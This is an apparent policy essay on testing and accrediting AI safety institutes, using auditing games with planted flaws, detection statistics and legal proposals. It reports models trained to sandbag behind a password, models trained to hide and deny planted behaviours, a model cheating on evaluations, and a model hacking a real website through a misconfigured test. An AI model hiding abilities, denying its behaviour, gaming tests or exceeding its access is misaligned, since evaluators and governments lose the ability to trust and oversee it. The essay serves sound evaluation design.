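A later experiment included harmless models. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), most of them from UK AISI, tested whether evaluators could detect sandbagging, in which a model hides what it can do. One team prepared five models. Two performed worse than they could unless the prompt contained a password, so the organisers could prove that the hidden ability was there. The other three had no hidden ability, but the team gave them odd habits, such as switching languages, to make them look suspicious.

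A second team of three or four people had to identify which models were sandbagging. To win outright, it had to assign at least a 90% probability of sandbagging to every sandbagging model and at most 50% to every harmless one, and support its accusations with clear evidence. After 160 person-hours, it had classified one of the five models correctly, having missed one of the sandbagging models and accused all three harmless ones.

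The team then got 80 more person-hours and permission to train the models, a powerful way to bring out hidden abilities. It found the sandbagging model it had missed, but still classified only two of the five correctly. Training on even a single worked example restored the hidden abilities. But training sometimes improved the harmless models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging.

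This result is an unfair measure of the evaluators' ability, because the first team had designed the models to defeat them, and their methods mostly worked in an easier practice round. Taylor and colleagues warn that ten models and one team are too few to estimate how often evaluators succeed. Their experiment is more useful as a design for a proficiency test, and it shows how much a test would miss if every model in it had something wrong with it.

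AuditBench shows how an organiser could produce many more test models. Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 models by planting 14 behaviours, including flattery and a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, in four versions each. They varied how they trained the models to adopt the behaviour and to deny it.

An AI agent acting as the investigator identified the behaviour in 35.5% of its attempts with ordinary chat alone, and in 58% with the best extra tool. The scoring was lenient, because the agent could make ten guesses and needed only one to be right. A list of ten suspected flaws from an institute would be of little use to a government if nine were imaginary. AuditBench also has no flawless models, so an organiser would have to add some.

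### How many models would be enough?

The calculations below are illustrations and don't come from any of these experiments. Suppose an institute examines ten models with planted flaws and finds nine of the flaws. Its score is 90%, but in only ten trials luck plays a large part. The lowest detection rate that is reasonably compatible with this result is the rate p at which an institute would find nine or more flaws just 2.5% of the time:

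10p⁹(1 − p) + p¹⁰ = 0.025

This gives a p of about 0.555, or 55.5%, which is the lower limit of the 95% interval for the institute's true detection rate. The same reasoning gives an upper limit of 99.7%. If the institute finds all the flaws in n models, the lower limit comes from a simpler equation, pⁿ = 0.025.

| Planted flaws found | Score | 95% interval for the true detection rate |
|---|---|---|
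| 9 of 10 | 90% | 55% to 99.7% |
| 10 of 10 | 100% | 69% to 100% |
| 27 of 30 | 90% | 73% to 98% |
| 30 of 30 | 100% | 88% to 100% |
| 72 of 72 | 100% | 95% to 100% |

With ten models, a state couldn't distinguish an excellent institute from one that misses more than four flaws in ten. It also couldn't safely rank two institutes. If one found nine of ten flaws and another found six, the gap could be due to chance. Two equally good institutes that found 15 of 20 flaws between them would differ by at least three flaws about 30% of the time.

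An institute that called every model dangerous would find every planted flaw, so the test also needs clean models. If an institute raises no false alarms on ten clean models, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 31%. If it raises none on 30, the upper limit falls to 12%.

False alarms matter more when real flaws are rare. Suppose one in ten submitted models has a serious hidden flaw, and an institute flags 90% of flawed models but also 10% of clean ones. Of 100 models, it would flag nine of the ten flawed ones and nine of the 90 clean ones. Half of its alarms would then be false, and governments and developers might learn to ignore them.

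The institute would pass the other 82 models, one of which would be flawed. If its detection rate were 55%, the lower end of the confidence interval for a score of nine out of ten, it would pass four or five flawed models instead of one, and a state relying on its reports couldn't tell which had happened.

Thirty flawed and 30 clean models seem a reasonable minimum, but testing them would take a lot of work. Taylor and colleagues' evaluators had 240 person-hours for five models, or 48 hours each. At that rate, 60 models would take 2,880 person-hours, or 18 weeks of full-time work for a team of four. This would cover only one risk area. Skill at finding hidden hacking abilities may not carry over to biology, so an institute that wanted listings in three areas might have to take three such tests.

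AI agents could speed this up considerably, and it would be fair to let an institute use them in the test if it already uses them in its normal work. The organiser could also send the same models to every institute at once instead of building a new set for each.

### Are planted flaws like real ones?

The intervals above allow for luck, but they are valid only if the test models are as hard to investigate as the ones an institute meets in its work. In AuditBench, the AI agent identified the hidden behaviour in 51.3% of attempts on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, averaged across tools. The planted behaviours were the same in both groups, but the models had been trained differently, both to show the behaviour and to deny it. An organiser could therefore more than double an evaluator's score by choosing a different training method.

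Planted flaws may be unrealistically easy to find. Researchers usually plant a flaw by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a narrow set of examples. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), Minder, Dumas and colleagues compared models' internal activity before and after such training and found traces of the training topic even when the models were processing unrelated text. An AI agent with access to these traces was more than twice as good at identifying the training's general purpose as agents that could only question the models, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details.

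An institute could use these traces to score well in a proficiency test without being any better at its real work. The organiser can make this harder by not revealing which model it started from, since the method needs the original for comparison. Mixing unrelated material into the training data also removes most of the trace, according to Minder and colleagues. However, this sometimes stops the model from learning the flaw properly, and other traces may remain.

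Planted flaws can also be unrealistically hard to find. Taylor and colleagues trained their models directly to underperform, as a dishonest developer might. They point out that these models had no need to reason about sandbagging in writing, whereas a model that came to sandbag by itself might, and evaluators could read that reasoning. But a model that reasoned about its strategy could also adapt to the evaluators' methods, making it harder to catch.

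Investigators taking a proficiency test also know that the organiser has probably hidden a flaw, so they will look harder than they would in a routine evaluation. The organiser has to think of the flaw before planting it, so the test can't show whether an institute would notice a problem that nobody has imagined.

One remedy is to include flaws that arose naturally. An organiser could collect logs in which experts had confirmed that a model cheated, as METR did with GPT-5.4, and see whether an institute corrects the score. The organiser could also give the institute tasks with confirmed defects, like those in ScienceAgentBench, and count how many defects it reports. The material would have to be unpublished, or the institute could look up the answers. These exercises would test how well an institute interprets results and chooses tests, but they wouldn't show whether it can bring out a model's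 hidden abilities.

Planted models are still the best option for that. The organiser should use several training methods and publish the scores for each, because an average would depend on the mix of methods. It could also hide a harmless skill in the models, such as translating an invented language, so that nobody has to build a model that can help with a biological weapon.

### How long a good result would last

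Developers keep adjusting their models and the software around them, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion about a single model may become misleading in some respects "within days or weeks". They want every finding to state the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse automatically when those conditions change.

Evidence about an institute's competence should last longer, since a skilled team can also test the next version, but the work is changing. OpenAI's playbook describes how evaluators used to ask a model a question and judge the answer, whereas now they often have to test agents that use tools and work through many steps. An institute that proved its skill with chatbots would have shown little about its ability to elicit an agent's best performance.

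Safety procedures can become outdated too. OpenAI attributes the July incident at UK AISI, and a similar one at the private evaluator Irregular, to the combination of test set-ups and more capable models. At Irregular, the testers thought they had cut the agents off from the internet, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. A target's invented name happened to match a real website, and a model broke into that site. The mistake would have mattered less with a model that couldn't break into websites.

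The proficiency tests run so far are also becoming outdated. The hidden-ability game and the main AuditBench experiments both used versions of Llama 3.3 70B, a downloadable model far weaker than today's strongest systems. Doing well on them would be a useful basic test of an institute, but a state would also want to see it succeed with a recent model. The AuditBench models are public, so anyone can practise on them. Sheshadri and colleagues also point out that people who have learned the answers can't take the same test again, so every round needs new models.

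WHO's first listings last five years, which would be much too long for an AI safety institute. One year seems more realistic, though this is a judgement. An institute should retake the test sooner if it loses key specialists, if developers release a new kind of system or if it misses something serious.

A shorter term leaves less time to collect evidence. Suppose an institute receives five flawed and five clean models every two months. At 48 person-hours each, they would occupy a team of four for three of every nine or so weeks. After a year, the institute would have examined 30 flawed models, and a perfect score would put the lower limit on its detection rate at 88%. If models changed so fast that only the last six months counted, only 15 flawed models would count, and a perfect score would put the lower limit at 78%. To get back to 88%, the team would have to examine twice as many models,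 which would take about two-thirds of its time.

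## Who could grant such a standing, and would states accept it?

No organisation could now do for AI safety institutes what WHO does for medicines regulators. WHO had a mandate from its member states, experienced assessors, money for the work and an outside advisory group to examine its findings. Large buyers of medicines also acted on its judgements, which made a listing worth the effort.

Some of this exists for AI, but it is spread across different bodies. The institutes have many of the government experts who know how to test models. Accreditation bodies have long experience of judging laboratories but probably little experience of advanced AI. A few governments can compel developers to cooperate. However, no purchaser comparable to the Global Fund appears to require a test by an approved institute. Until one does, an institute that submits to a hard evaluation risks its reputation for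 a modest benefit.

Governments could supply that incentive, because they buy AI models too. A health ministry could refuse to buy any model that no approved institute had tested. A developer might ignore such a rule in one small country, but probably not in thirty that adopted it together.

### The institutes' own network

The ten-member network of institutes is the obvious candidate to grant such a standing because it has the people to do the assessments. Some of its members have already run the same tests and found mistakes in each other's work. For example, a team from Japan and Canada could peer-review the Australian institute by reading its files and watching it test a model.

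Nobody seems to have asked the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to judge its members. Its mission statement described them as "technical organisations" that aim to advance AI safety. Its first guidance is meant to support third-party evaluators, according to UK AISI, and it plans to agree on further guidance next, particularly for AI agents. It doesn't appear to have published a procedure for removing an institute that does poor work.

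The members also answer to governments with aims of their own. The American institute, CAISI, is part of the standards agency NIST. NIST says in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that CAISI takes part to further practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". A country outside the network, especially one that Washington considers authoritarian, would therefore have reason to doubt that the network's list was neutral, even though American experts can still judge a test score fairly.

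### Laboratory accreditation

Procedures already exist for accrediting laboratories and for getting other countries to accept the result. ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories, requires a laboratory to have competent staff, use validated methods, estimate the uncertainty of its measurements, and compare its results with those of other laboratories where it can. A national accreditation body sends assessors to check this, then accredits the laboratory for the particular tests it does well.

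Foreigners then need a reason to trust the accreditation body. Suppose a laboratory in Kenya tests coffee for pesticides and an importer in Japan wants to use the results. Three layers of checking support the laboratory's certificate:

- Kenya's accreditation body assesses the laboratory.
- Experts from other accreditation bodies assess Kenya's accreditation body. This is called peer evaluation.
- Experts from other regions assess the regional group that organises those peer evaluations.

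Two international associations, ILAC and IAF, ran this system and set out its two upper layers in IAF/ILAC (2023). A single organisation, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated, replaced them on 1 January 2026. According to its launch announcement (Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated, 2026), one recognition arrangement will now cover everything the two older ones did. Spain's accreditation body, ENAC, reports that 156 accreditation bodies were among the first members.

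In a peer evaluation, a visiting team checks the accreditation body against ISO/IEC 17011, the standard for accreditors. *EA peer evaluation process* (Van Laethem, 2013) describes how this worked in Europe. The body sent the team a self-assessment and other documents, including a report on its use of proficiency tests. The team studied them, interviewed staff and assessors, and followed individual files through the whole process. It also did "witnessing". *Policies & Procedures for an MLA Among Accreditation Bodies* (IAAC, 2018), the rules of the accreditors' group for the Americas, defines this as watching the accreditation body at work in a laboratory.

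According to IAAC's *Peer evaluator*, accreditation bodies nominate experts to become evaluators. Before they qualify, these experts take a course with a theoretical and a practical assessment, then join an evaluation under supervision. IAF/ILAC's rulebook, *ECA ILAC/IAF A2* (2018), has procedures for appeals, re-evaluation, and suspending or withdrawing a body's recognition.

An AI safety institute could seek accreditation for a well-defined test, such as running a fixed set of hacking tasks with answers that anyone can check. Accreditors are more independent than the institutes' network because they have little stake in whether a model looks safe. The new organisation also covers the accreditation of proficiency testing providers, according to *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated*, a page from BIPM, the international bureau for measurement standards. So an accreditor could also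 check any organisation that tests the institutes by sending them models with planted flaws.

The weakness is that the peers don't repeat the laboratory's tests. They watch the accreditor's assessors, who watch the laboratory, so the system depends on whether those assessors understand the work. Most people who understand AI testing well enough probably work for an institute, a private evaluator or a developer.

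Accreditation also suits methods that a laboratory can validate in advance. The British team broke GPT-5.5's safeguards with special software that an accreditor could hardly have approved beforehand. Accreditation would probably work for routine tests, but it would show much less about whether an institute can find a danger nobody has described yet.

### The United Nations and the OECD

A United Nations body would have the broadest mandate, with both the United States and China among its members. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI, but its mandate is to summarise research for governments, not to evaluate institutes. Giving a UN body that mandate and staffing it could take years. WHO took nine years from its member states' resolution on evaluating regulators to its first listings.

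The OECD, whose members are mostly rich democracies, already runs a comparable scheme for chemicals. Under a 1981 decision, its members accept one another's safety data if the laboratory followed OECD rules, and they examine each other's systems for enforcing those rules. This is a useful precedent because it covers test results that governments use in their own decisions. But China isn't an OECD member, and the OECD would have to borrow AI testers, most likely from the institutes it would be judging.

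### The EU's AI Office

The AI Office is the only candidate with legal power over developers. The EU's AI Act also lets the European Commission, to which the office belongs, appoint independent experts to carry out evaluations for it. To use that power well, the Commission has to decide which evaluators are competent, and it can stop using any that perform poorly. Other countries could copy its choices without needing permission, much as medicines regulators rely on EMA.

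A formal European list of institutes would be harder to defend. The AI Office also tests models and belongs to the network, so it would have to judge its partners and either judge itself or leave itself off the list. Because it also regulates American companies, many people in Washington would see a refusal to list the American institute as part of a trade dispute, whatever the evidence.

### American laws and bills on approving evaluators

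National governments could approve evaluators themselves. American laws and proposals so far concern private evaluators that developers hire, so they wouldn't directly help a foreign state choose an institute. But they come closest to defining in law what makes an AI evaluator competent.

Illinois became the first US state to require audits when its governor signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act in July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, explain that developers with annual revenue above $500 million must hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the act and assesses its internal controls, so it could confirm that a developer had tested its model as promised without establishing whether the test was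 any good. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires an auditor to have "demonstrated competence", including technical expertise in the safety of advanced models. Malackowski and Malackowski (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, point out that the act sets up no licence, register or disciplinary board. They run an AI assurance company and could profit from a formal profession, but an earlier text of the act supports their reading. That text bars the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other and bars any payment that depends on the result, but it leaves the developer to decide whether an auditor is competent.

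Congress is considering a stricter approach in the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Developers that had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI over the previous three years would each have to hire a federally licensed "independent verification organization". This verifier would judge whether the developer's safety measures are adequate, report at least every six months and disclose any important limits on its access. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending would also need a yearly audit of whether they follow their own safety framework, but that auditor would not need a licence.

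A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would grant the licences, with advice from expert panels on particular risks. Applicants would have to show that they are independent of the AI industry and submit a plan describing their methods, their staff's qualifications and how they would keep up with new models. The bill doesn't require a practical test, so a licence could depend mainly on documents, as a WHO maturity level does. The Under Secretary could add a test through regulations, and could order a new assessment to reproduce a verifier's findings.

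The rules for losing a licence are more demanding. The Under Secretary would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had verified turned out not to be acceptably safe, unless it had identified the problem, recommended an adequate remedy and been ignored. A verifier whose methods had become obsolete would also lose its licence. These rules use a verifier's record of past decisions, but that evidence may be available only after a disaster.

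The licence would also protect verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they had assessed, except in cases of wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. This protection would make it easier to find organisations willing to do the work, but it would remove one reason for them to be careful, so the government would have to be more careful about whom it licensed.

According to Cybersecurity Dive, an earlier draft would have had CAISI certify the verifiers, making the American institute's own competence matter even more. Some in the industry objected to that draft's "aggressive auditing regime", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, likes the bill because it licenses organisations instead of writing technical standards into law, where they would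 soon be out of date. The House referred the bill to two committees on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), and it was still before Congress in October.

That month Politico published a rival draft that Anthropic had been circulating. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that evaluators would only have to register with the Commerce Department, and that developers could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, adds that evaluators could certify themselves and that the department could never set standards for them. He quotes Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI, who expects auditors to compete to offer the "least bothersome audits" at the lowest price.

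Bullock's worry applies to the FRONTIER Act too, since developers would still choose their own verifiers, but a lenient verifier could lose its licence. Anthropic has promised to rewrite the part of its draft that overrides state laws, and has suggested that later proposals would address some of the other criticisms. Hashim says both bills would override state laws on advanced AI, such as the one in Illinois. If Congress passed either bill in time, the Illinois audits might never begin.

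### Britain's proposed Manchester Compact

Britain is seeking an international agreement before it introduces its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the G20, which Britain will chair in 2027, to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails, one of which is that "independent experts can check developers are managing those risks".

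The announcement doesn't specify who would count as an independent expert or who would decide. The AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and these may cover both points. Without rules on this, the compact would increase demand for trusted evaluators but wouldn't help anyone identify them.

The G20 has no permanent staff to evaluate institutes, but its members include the United States, China and the European Union. It could ask another organisation to do the work, which would give that organisation the mandate that all the candidates now lack.

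### Secrecy and rivalry

A government might refuse to let foreigners examine its institute. Tests for biological or cyber weapons can draw on classified knowledge, and publishing a weakness would show attackers which dangers the institute tends to miss.

This objection is serious for a review of files but weaker for a proficiency test, in which the institute receives models, examines them on its own premises and sends back its findings. The organiser could publish the names of institutes that passed and keep the details confidential, though relying states would then learn less. According to UK AISI, Canada's institute recommends a similar compromise for evaluation reports, in which evaluators are open about their purpose and methods but withhold hazardous data and ways around safeguards.

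Rivalry between the United States and China is harder to deal with. China isn't in the institutes' network, and neither country is likely to welcome the other's assessors. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Burnham has presented Britain as an honest broker. But *How the UK should push for safer AI* (Krasodomski, 2026) argues that the British plan needs the support of both powers.

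Technical cooperation can survive some political hostility. WHO included the Chinese and American regulators on its transitional list for medical devices months after the United States announced that it had left the organisation. Accreditors from both countries have also long belonged to the same arrangement for ordinary laboratories. AI testing is more sensitive, because the same skills can help a state attack its rivals' computers, so two competing lists are a real possibility.

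Two lists would be inconvenient, but a small state could consult both. For models that anyone can download, it could also rely on an institute in a third country, which wouldn't need permission from Washington or Beijing to test them. With closed models, the state would depend on whichever institutes the developer allowed to test them, even if there were a single worldwide list.

### Partners, costs and careless trust

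Institutes that evaluate one another have reasons to be gentle. An institute criticised this year may evaluate its critic next year, and the two need each other's help in the meantime. Accreditation bodies face the same temptation and try to control it with trained evaluators, appeals and checks from other regions. These safeguards should catch obvious favouritism, but they do less to counter the members' shared interest in protecting the system's reputation. A test with planted flaws leaves less room for favours, because the organiser sets the right answers before anyone submits a result. Since the organiser controls the answers, it shouldn't be one of the institutes.

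The staff time needed to qualify could keep small institutes off a list. A full proficiency test could occupy a small team for months, and the team might have to stop testing real models during that time. Narrow listings would help. Kenya's institute, for example, could apply to be listed only for judging how AI agents behave in Kiswahili.

An international scheme could also raise money by charging large AI developers, provided they had no say in how it was spent. According to Levi and colleagues, Illinois can charge large developers for the cost of running its act. The organiser could save money by starting with a short test that excludes clearly weak institutes, and reserving the full test for institutes that many states want to rely on. France's institute similarly advises evaluators to begin with light tests and go deeper only if these find something.

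A list could also make states careless. A busy ministry might accept a report on biological weapons from an institute listed only for cyberattacks, and no rule can force officials to read the details. But without a list, officials would still have to decide which institutes to trust, probably by network membership or a country's general reputation, and neither specifies which subjects an institute can be trusted on or when that trust expires.

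### Doing without a list

States could instead choose an institute and deal with it directly. Burnham has offered other countries the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute. A government that accepts could ask its own questions and perhaps see findings the institute would never publish. For a close ally with some experts of its own, dealing directly may well be better than using a list.

It would work less well for most other countries. If 30 states each examined ten institutes, they would carry out 300 examinations, whereas a shared evaluator would need only ten. Few of the 30 could do even one properly, so most would probably follow their existing alliances. A very good institute in a less powerful country could then be overlooked, as South Korea's medicines regulator might have been under the old "stringent" label.

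There may also be too few institutes to justify a list. The network has only ten members, and an official could read about all of them in an afternoon. A permanent organisation with its own assessors, advisory group and appeals procedure would be excessive for so few. That is a good reason not to copy WHO's whole scheme now, but testing is still needed because reading about the institutes won't reveal which of them can find a dangerous ability that a model is hiding. An independent organiser could run blind tests for willing institutes and publish the results for each risk area, without granting anyone a formal standing. If Illinois's audits go ahead or Congress starts to license verifiers, there will soon be many more evaluators to compare.
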